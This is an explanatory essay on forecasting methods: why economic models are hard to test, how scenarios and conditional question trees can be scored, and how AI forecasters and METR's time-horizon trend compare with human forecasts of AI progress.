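The laws of the atmosphere don't change. Jensen emphasizes that the conservation of energy and momentum gives physical modellers equations that are reliable even under new conditions, and that societies have nothing comparable. *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* (Helbing, 2010) lists changes in the "rules of the game" over time among the difficulties of social modelling. A neural network can therefore learn about storms in 2026 from a storm in 1985, while data on Austrian interest rates from before the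 country adopted the euro are a doubtful guide to rates today.

Measurements of the economy are also sparse. The eight series in the VAR comparison contain 312 numbers for the whole ten-year test. A weather centre that receives ten million observations a day collects that many in about three seconds. Many weather observations repeat information from nearby ones, so the comparison overstates the difference, but it is still very large. Austria counts its households in a census only once a decade.

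Sparse data make it hard to tell whether a change to a model has improved it. Suppose a new version reduces the average error by 5 percent, but the difference between the two versions' errors varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of 50 percent. After *n* independent forecasts, the average difference has a standard error of 50/√*n* percent, so it takes about 400 forecasts for the improvement to be twice its standard error. Collecting that many would take 100 years for an economist who gets one independent result per quarter, but 200 days for a weather forecaster who gets one every five days from each of ten distant regions.

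Waiting would not solve the economist's problem, because the economy would change in the meantime. It helps to test many countries at once, as Wiese and colleagues did, but a worldwide recession affects most of them together. Better software makes such tests easier to run. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) rewrites Poledna's model as free software that runs the full-size version 43 times faster than the original code. It also adds a program that scores any variant against a simple baseline in many countries.

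### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A storm doesn't change course when people hear a forecast. People may leave its path, which reduces the harm, but forecasters can still check whether the storm arrived. An economic forecast, however, can affect what it predicts. Helbing lists this feedback among the differences between social and physical systems, because the observer is part of the society under study.

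Suppose inflation will be 5 percent if nobody acts, and the central bank aims for 2 percent. For each point by which the published forecast *f* exceeds 2 percent, the bank raises interest rates enough to reduce inflation by 0.8 points. Inflation will then be

*π* = 5 − 0.8(*f* − 2).

If the forecaster publishes 5 percent, inflation will be 2.6 percent. The forecast will look badly wrong, even though inflation would have been 5 percent without a response. If the forecaster publishes 3.67 percent, inflation will also be 3.67 percent. As the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1954, a forecaster can allow for the reaction. To do so, the forecaster must know how strong the reaction will be.

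The less accurate forecast may be more useful here because it brings inflation closer to the target. Epidemic projections can likewise be less accurate but more useful if they persuade people to stay at home. Reactions can also make a forecast come true, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. In all these cases, comparing the forecast with the outcome is not enough to test the model, because people's response to the forecast affects the outcome.

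### Which conditions matter most

Weather and economics differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Intermediate cases help separate the differences. The climate follows stable laws, but researchers can't test climate projections often. Most past projections of global temperature were still good, so stable laws can partly make up for slow testing. Learned weather models deal with equally stable laws but learn from data, so nobody has to write the laws down, and forecasts improved. Dense data can therefore replace explicit equations as long as the system keeps working in the same way.

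The M5 competition tested forecasts of Walmart's sales, which depend on human behaviour. Shoppers obey no conservation law, but Walmart had daily records for tens of thousands of sales series, and the winning team's complex models beat simple ones. Shoppers never saw the forecasts, so they had no reason to react to them. Human behaviour alone therefore does not make complex models fail, at least over 28 days in a chain of shops that was changing slowly.

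The number of variables still matters when modellers have to estimate from little data how each one affects the others, as the VAR's large errors suggest. Weather modellers can avoid much of this estimation by using physical laws. Economists have no such laws for how households will respond to a new tax, so they have to estimate each extra relationship in their models from the same few observations. If a government introduced a tax change on different dates in different regions and recorded the results, economists would have better evidence of how households respond than many more years of national GDP figures would give them.

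## Scenarios and how to make them testable

Economists and epidemiologists who look a year ahead often have to allow for decisions that nobody has made yet. Stating these decisions as assumptions in a scenario helps with planning but makes the projection hard to score, because reality seldom matches the assumptions exactly.

### What a scenario adds to a list of forecasts

Suppose a health ministry forecasts a 50 percent chance of each of three events next year: a new variant of a virus arrives, an updated vaccine is approved, and hospitals run out of beds. These forecasts don't show how the events are connected, so the chance that the variant arrives and hospitals run out of beds could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Three yes-or-no events can combine in eight ways, and ten can combine in 1,024.

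A scenario follows one combination of events through time. It puts the events in order because timing can change the outcome. For example, a vaccine that may prevent a wave if it is approved before a variant arrives may come too late if it is approved three months later. A scenario can also include interactions, such as people staying at home once they hear that hospitals are full. It states its conditions, for example that the government won't close schools.

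### The arithmetic of a ten-step story

Every added step makes a story less likely to come true in full. If ten steps are independent and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

| Chance of each step | All ten happen | At least eight happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |

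A scenario can be a fairly good guide even though it will probably be wrong somewhere. An outcome may also be more likely than any single path to it. If a banking crisis can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 3 percent chance, the chance of a crisis is 30 percent.

Real steps are rarely independent. The general rule is

P(all) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × P(*A*₃ given *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

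Suppose all ten steps depend on whether batteries become cheap, which has a 50 percent chance. Each step has a 98 percent chance of happening if they do and a 62 percent chance if they don't, so its overall chance is still 80 percent. The chance that all ten happen is (0.98¹⁰ + 0.62¹⁰) ÷ 2, or about 41 percent, nearly four times the chance if the steps were independent.

Dependence between events can also lower the chance that they all happen. If a government can afford only eight of ten projects and picks them at random, each project has an 80 percent chance of being funded, but the chance that all ten are funded is zero.

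Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps needs to know what the author meant by each one. If the author estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, multiplying is correct, and ten steps at 80 percent each give the whole scenario a probability of about 11 percent. If the author estimated each step on its own, the product can be much too low or much too high.

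### How imagining a future makes it seem likelier

People often judge a story more probable after imagining it in detail, although the added detail should make it seem less probable. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts using a method from scenario consultants, who have clients imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story of how each could come about. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*, a 2006 blog post about Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*.

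The experts worked through many possible futures for the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158 percent. Someone who bet on those numbers would pay $1.58 for a set of tickets, one for each outcome, when exactly one ticket will pay $1.

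The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would restore the total, turning a forecast of 40 percent into 25 percent. But this would reverse the loss of accuracy only if the exercise had inflated every probability by the same factor, and it probably inflated the probabilities of vivid stories more than those of dull ones.

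The exercise most affected the specialists Tetlock classed as foxes, who draw on many ideas. Foxes were generally better forecasters than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. But hedgehogs dismissed the odder possibilities, which protected them from the exercise's effect.

A later experiment produced more favorable results for scenarios. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each module took about 45 minutes. Volunteers in scenario training learned to think of more futures and use decision trees, but they were also warned about probabilities that total more than 100 percent. Those in probability training learned habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before and averaging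 several estimates.

On the 85 questions that closed in the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still, but the gains were small. Among forecasters who worked alone, the average score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on Brier's original scale. The scenario module combined imagination with a warning about its dangers, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. But it suggests that a short warning may be enough to prevent the worst of the inflation Tetlock had found.

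### Scenarios as preparation

Many planners would answer that Tetlock tested scenarios for a purpose they were never meant to serve. According to Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on scenario planning, scenarios are not predictions and need not be exhaustive or mutually exclusive. If they can overlap, their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. The purpose is to prepare for surprises, and the slides quote the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

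Rehearsing an unlikely scenario can be worthwhile when preparing for it takes little time or money. For example, a hospital that rehearses a cyberattack during a flu epidemic may discover that its emergency phone list is stored on a server the attack would disable. Fixing that is worthwhile even if the chance of such an attack is one in a thousand.

This answer is weaker where preparation is expensive. The hospital can't build a new wing for every scenario, and as in the cost rule for evacuations, whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on the probability of the event. Planners who decline to state a probability still have to choose which precautions to fund, and in doing so they implicitly judge which futures are likely enough to matter.

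### Two ways to look ahead in a pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American modellers used both approaches at once. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in April 2020, collected and published weekly forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths one to four weeks ahead, which anyone could compare with reported figures within a month. Its organisers flagged even the four-week forecasts of cases and hospitalisations as unreliable. Over several months, new variants and changes in behaviour add much more uncertainty.

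The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, turned those influences into assumptions and projected 3 to 12 months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds of projections the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

In each round, the coordinators asked public health officials which questions mattered most. They usually chose two uncertainties or decisions and set two levels for each, for four scenarios. For example, a round could combine low or high vaccine uptake with a less or more transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams then fitted their own models to the data and projected a range of outcomes for every scenario. Most of the models divided the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculated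 how people moved between them.

The hub then combined the teams' results by averaging the probabilities that their models assigned to each outcome. If one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions and another projects 5,000 to 6,000, this method keeps both possibilities. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give 3,000 to 4,000, which neither model supports. From the fourth round on, the hub also dropped the most extreme values before averaging.

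### How long the assumptions lasted

Howerton and colleagues checked the assumptions by asking whether the true value fell between the two levels in the scenarios. If the scenarios set vaccine coverage at 70 and 80 percent, a true figure of 76 percent counted as a success. Of the 19 pairs of assumptions they could compare with data, 14 succeeded. In one round both assumed vaccination levels were too low, and in another both were too high.

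A wide enough range will always pass this test. A range from 5 to 95 percent coverage would almost certainly contain the actual figure, but it would hardly help anyone decide how many beds to prepare. The success rate means little unless the two assumed levels are also close enough to support a decision.

New variants caused the most trouble. In half of the 14 rounds, a change in the dominant variant led to a major departure from the assumptions. Howerton and colleagues report that scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unanticipated variant took over. Each of the first four rounds looked 26 weeks ahead, but Alpha or Delta made their assumptions outdated after 13 to 22 weeks. The hub also took five weeks on average to publish projections after finalizing the scenarios. Omicron emerged while the hub was preparing the tenth round, and the hub never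 released that round.

From the thirteenth round on, the scenarios always allowed for variants that could escape immunity. Howerton and colleagues treated these rounds as valid throughout, but they had no data to check the assumptions about immune escape. The later scenarios may have been counted as valid for longer partly because they were harder to contradict, so this is weaker evidence of good design than the early rounds' successes on vaccination.

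### Scoring the projections

A projection can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model was wrong. To focus on model error, Howerton and colleagues discarded all weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios whose assumptions came closest to the truth. This left 31 percent of the original scenario-week combinations.

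They chose scenarios by assumptions rather than results. This matters because a hub that publishes four widely spaced projections will often have one near the truth by luck.

The scoring method rewards ranges that are narrow but still contain the outcome. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *o* with probability 1 − *α*, the score is the width, *u* − *l*, plus a penalty of 2/*α* times any distance by which *o* falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. A 95 percent range of 1,000 to 3,000 admissions scores 2,000 if the outcome is 2,500, but 2,000 + 40 × 500 = 22,000 if the outcome is 3,500. A wider range of 500 to 4,000 scores 3,500 in both cases. The full score combines the scores of 11 such ranges with the error of the middle estimate.

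Howerton and colleagues compared the combined projections, or ensemble, with individual models and two other forecasts. One was a baseline that kept cases at their current level. The other used the Forecast Hub's forecasts from four weeks before each date.

| | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
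| Ensemble's error compared with the flat baseline | 46% smaller | 39% smaller | 58% smaller |
| Ensemble's error compared with four-week forecasts | 48% larger | 41% larger | 104% larger |

The individual models were badly overconfident, and combining them into an ensemble removed much, but not all, of that overconfidence. Across 14 rounds and three outcomes, the ensemble ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons, more often than any single model, and in the top three in 39.

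The comparison with the four-week forecasts mostly measures how much accuracy is lost by looking further ahead, because the Forecast Hub could use data that appeared months after the scenario teams had finished. The flat baseline is a fairer comparison but should be easy to beat, since an epidemic seldom stays level for half a year. In the worst round, the ensemble's error for cases was more than three times the baseline's. This comparison also favours the ensemble somewhat, because Howerton and colleagues picked the most realistic scenarios afterwards, while there was only one baseline projection.

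The ensemble was less good at predicting changes of direction. It correctly projected whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat in 43 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for random guessing and 34 percent for assuming the current trend would continue. It identified only 24 percent of the increases, the periods when hospitals most need a warning.

Realistic assumptions did not always produce accurate projections. The scenarios for Delta had the variant's transmissibility about right, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Protection from vaccines faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour after infections fell in early summer. For Omicron, the assumptions were again realistic, and the projections were very good. The modellers had early data from South Africa, and the variant evaded immunity so well that differences in existing protection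 mattered less.

The Delta projections were inaccurate but may still have been useful, because they indicated while infections were low that another surge was likely, which a flat baseline could not have shown.

### Testing a projection whose conditions never quite occurred

One way to test a conditional projection is to use the scenario closest to what happened. When the truth falls midway between two scenarios, a tester can interpolate. For example, a model might project 10,000 weekly admissions at 70 percent vaccine coverage and 6,000 at 80 percent. If its results change steadily with coverage, it implies about 8,000 admissions at 75 percent. If coverage turned out to be 75 percent and there were 9,500 admissions, the projection would be about 1,500 too low, an error that the vaccination assumption can't explain.

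Howerton and colleagues suggest that it would be better to rerun the original models with the true vaccination figures and variant properties. Zeke Hausfather's team did something similar for climate models when they adjusted old projections for the actual changes in greenhouse gases. The test is fair only if modellers archive their models beforehand, because anyone who knows the outcome can adjust other parameters to reach it. Testers also need to measure the true conditions independently. Nobody had good enough data on how closely Americans followed rules on masks and gatherings, so that part of the early scenarios remains untested.

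Projections can also be used to check whether the models represent the causes correctly. If they do, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should usually be the most accurate. In the hub's record, this was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, less realistic projections did at least as well, and Howerton and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

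Officials often care most about the difference between scenarios, which is the hardest part to test. Two rounds in 2022 directly informed the recommendation to offer new boosters to a wide range of ages, a decision that depended on comparing scenarios with and without a broad booster campaign. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions with boosters and 130,000 without. The government offers boosters, and 120,000 people go to hospital. The first projection was 20,000 too low, but the claim that boosters would prevent 30,000 admissions may still be correct, because nobody knows whether there would have been 125,000 or 160,000 without them. Vaccine trials can provide partial evidence, and so can comparing regions that start the campaign on different dates, as can be done with a tax change.

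### Questions that show which scenario is emerging

Modellers can run conditions through equations, but many important scenarios, such as the future of an alliance, have no agreed model. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed another way to connect scenarios with evidence. Planners would first write the scenarios, then ask forecasters a cluster of narrow questions whose answers would give early signs of which one was emerging. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) uses the pandemic as its example. In one scenario the world soon returns to normal, and in another the virus persists for years and reverses globalisation. One question forecasters could answer and later score was whether an effective vaccine would be available by the following spring.

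Bayes' rule shows how much such a question can reveal. Suppose a planner thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and that an early vaccine has an 80 percent chance in the first but only a 40 percent chance in the second. If the vaccine arrives early, the probability of the first scenario rises to

0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 67 percent.

If it doesn't, the probability falls to 25 percent. Four equally strong signs that all pointed to the first scenario would raise its probability to 94 percent if they were independent within each scenario. If all four depended on the same factory, they would count for little more than one.

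The planner can learn something even before the question resolves. If the planner considers the two scenarios equally likely, the chance of an early vaccine should be 60 percent, the average of 80 and 40 percent. If good forecasters put it at 45 percent, the planner should either lower the probability of the first scenario or revise the 80 and 40 percent figures.

Deciding which questions to ask is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, experimented with conditional trees from May 2022 to October 2023. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), it describes asking experts to build simplified Bayesian networks about catastrophic risk from AI. These networks are diagrams of events, with a probability for each event given the ones before it. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of public questions based on the study, 21 AI experts took part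 alongside skilled general forecasters. The final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and the study looked for nearer events that would be most informative about the answer.

The value of a question depends on how likely each answer is, as well as how much it would change the forecast. In an invented example, the final event has a 10 percent chance of happening. Indicator A has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, the final probability rises to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 5 percent. On average, learning the answer reduces a forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. Indicator B would raise the final probability to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening. Learning whether it happens reduces the expected score by just 0.0025, because the answer will almost certainly be no, which would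 barely change the forecast.

These calculations depend on the forecasters' own beliefs. Once the stated date arrives, anyone can check whether indicator A happened, but the claim that it should raise the final probability to 30 percent rests on judgement. If the final question resolved "yes" in 2100, hardly anyone would be alive to score that claim. A conditional tree can show what would change an expert's mind without showing that the change would be justified.

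Trees can still help people find the source of a disagreement. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes work with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains the approach, which is to ask people many conditional questions about the same final event and compare which conditions matter to each person. Suppose indicator A would move one person from 10 to 30 percent and another from 1 to 1.2 percent. They would be further apart if A happened, so they should look for their disagreement in what A implies.

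A newer method derives forecasting questions from scenarios. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes five steps. A team defines the problem, writes scenarios and breaks them into driving forces and observable signals, and turns the most informative signals into questions. It then arranges the questions on a map, uses the forecasts to update the scenarios, and briefs policymakers before starting again. If an answer is surprising, the team should reconsider the assumptions behind the scenario.

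There is little evidence so far on whether such combinations improve decisions. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in which forecasters and specialists used both scenarios and probabilities to assess AI policies. Testing whether this works better than either method alone would require assigning similar groups to different methods and comparing their choices, much as Mellers and colleagues compared groups' accuracy. RAND has now ended the forecasting programme that produced the five-step method and collected forecasts from several thousand people.

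### AI forecasters and large sets of questions

Cost has been an obstacle to question clusters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems are much cheaper. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, the top 15 entrants in an autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters spent about $1.40 per question.

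AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points on its head-to-head score. In the summer of 2026, they led by 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the humans by 12 points, so adding more AI systems to a team doesn't help if most of them are worse than those already on it.

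ForecastBench, a benchmark run by FRI, gives similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which FRI extrapolated to newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem because both teams answered the same new questions.

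A more serious limit for scenarios is that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly short-term, as Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Trees also need conditional forecasts. Alexander writes that when FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026.

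Forecasts that take little effort to produce make it possible to check a whole tree for contradictions. In the example above, indicator A's branches give the final event a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10 percent. If an AI system answers 25 percent when asked directly about that event, at least one of its numbers must be wrong, and the error is detectable before 2100. The same kind of check would have caught the error of the experts whose probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 percent. A tree can pass this check and still be inaccurate.

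A conditional forecast can also be correct and still mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose half of all states are about to have a surge in infections. Officials close schools in 70 percent of those states and in 30 percent of the others. Many people die in 80 percent of the states with a surge and in 20 percent of the rest, whether or not schools close. The chance of many deaths is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent where schools close, but only 38 percent where they stay open. Someone comparing these accurate forecasts could conclude that closing schools causes deaths, when it has no effect on them. An epidemic model avoids this error because the modeller closes the simulated schools without changing anything else, though the model may still get the effect of closure wrong.

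Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding the hidden variable. If they ask separately about states with and without a surge, the apparent effect of closing schools disappears. Alexander points out that ten such variables would produce 1,024 branches, which would be absurd to ask people to forecast but is feasible for AI. At $1.40 per forecast, they would cost about $1,400. But a system that is wrong about how the virus spreads would repeat the mistake in every branch, and the answers would not help if the list omits the variable that matters.

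FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to measure how well AI systems judge causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe what happened after the decision and what would have happened without it. This may show how much accuracy the systems lose when the question changes from what will happen to what a decision would cause, but it won't show how accurate they are about real epidemics.

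## Forecasting AI progress from single trends

AI progress depends on chips, money, research ideas and what developers train their models to do, and all of these affect one another. Many forecasters nevertheless pick a single measure and extend its trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

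### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the team used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

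Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the team fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.9, the model has a 35 percent chance of success on a two-hour task. It has an 80 percent chance on a 13-minute task, so its 80 percent time horizon is 13 minutes. In the study, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

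A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually works for less time, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

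Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The line implied a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days. The team extended the line to forecast when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. At seven months each, they would take 52 months, which agrees with the team's central estimate of mid-2029.

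### Twenty months later

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, almost four times the extrapolated figure. Going from 1 to 27 hours in those 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

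However, METR's latest figure comes from new, harder tasks. The same calculation gives a doubling every 3.5 months if Claude 3.7 Sonnet would manage only half an hour on the new tasks, and every 5.3 months if it would manage two hours. METR's current estimate is a doubling about every 3.6 months, which can differ from the 4.2 months because METR fits its trend to many models, not just the first and last.

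An earlier revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely moved, from 56 minutes to 60, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Progress since 2023 now looked faster, even though the models were the same.

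| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | One hour after 20 months | Doubling time, revised tasks | One hour after 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 13 hours | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 48 hours | 89 days | 115 hours |

Nobody could have used these rates in March 2025, because METR estimated them partly from later models. But they show that reasonable choices about which tasks to use and where to start the trend can change a 20-month extrapolation by a factor of nine.

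### Measuring longer tasks

Time horizons have no upper limit, but a set of tasks can measure them only up to a certain length. METR's revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at five of them. For the other 26, METR relied on estimates of how long people would take. From May 2026, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

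Suppose a model succeeds at 70 percent of eight-hour tasks, and the set has almost nothing longer. The horizon, where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent, then lies beyond the data, and its position depends on *β*. If *β* is 0.9, the horizon is about 20 hours, and if *β* is 0.6, it is about 33. If *β* is 0.6 and the true success rate is 80 percent instead of 70, which is hard to rule out with so few tasks, the horizon is 81 hours. Real estimates were just as uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

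Technical choices also start to matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, but affected earlier models less. An error that affects recent models more changes the estimated growth rate as well as the level.

Errors that affect all models equally matter less. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR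 gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and mean that horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Progress may also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this easier range.

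METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so comparisons with those people are a poor measure of further progress. Models still lag behind people on work that depends on judgement, but such work is hard to grade automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

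### Forecasts beside outcomes

Human forecasters can draw on more than a fitted line. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking people to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 respondents with the results. The last column of the table compares the size of the median answer's error with that of a baseline that assumes no change.

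| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
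| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks overall, although "no change" is a weak baseline in a field that improves this quickly. They were not typical of the public or AI researchers. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

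During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that later answers were generally more bullish. The near-perfect median of 40 percent therefore combines forecasts made before and after the announcement. A small group on Metaculus answered the same questions and did worse. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists forecasts of 65.7 percent for FrontierMath and 89.3 percent for SWE-bench Verified, both too high.

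Forecasts of 2026 mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and later checked his answers and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025, he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026.

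LEAP respondents also forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Todd reports that models reached three hours in April.

In the same survey, the median expert predicted that models would reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts and the public therefore predicted much slower progress than METR's long-run trend implied.

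Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These errors are not independent, because the same few models raised the scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks. A dozen low forecasts may therefore reflect one unexpectedly fast period.

### Revenue and unsolved mathematics

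The AI 2025 respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9. About half of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from a starting figure that was too low. The survey gave current annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, which included an August figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth. The $16 billion forecast implied a 3.4-fold increase from the survey's figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's.

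Superforecasters made a similar mistake about 2026, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. Todd reports that the companies passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

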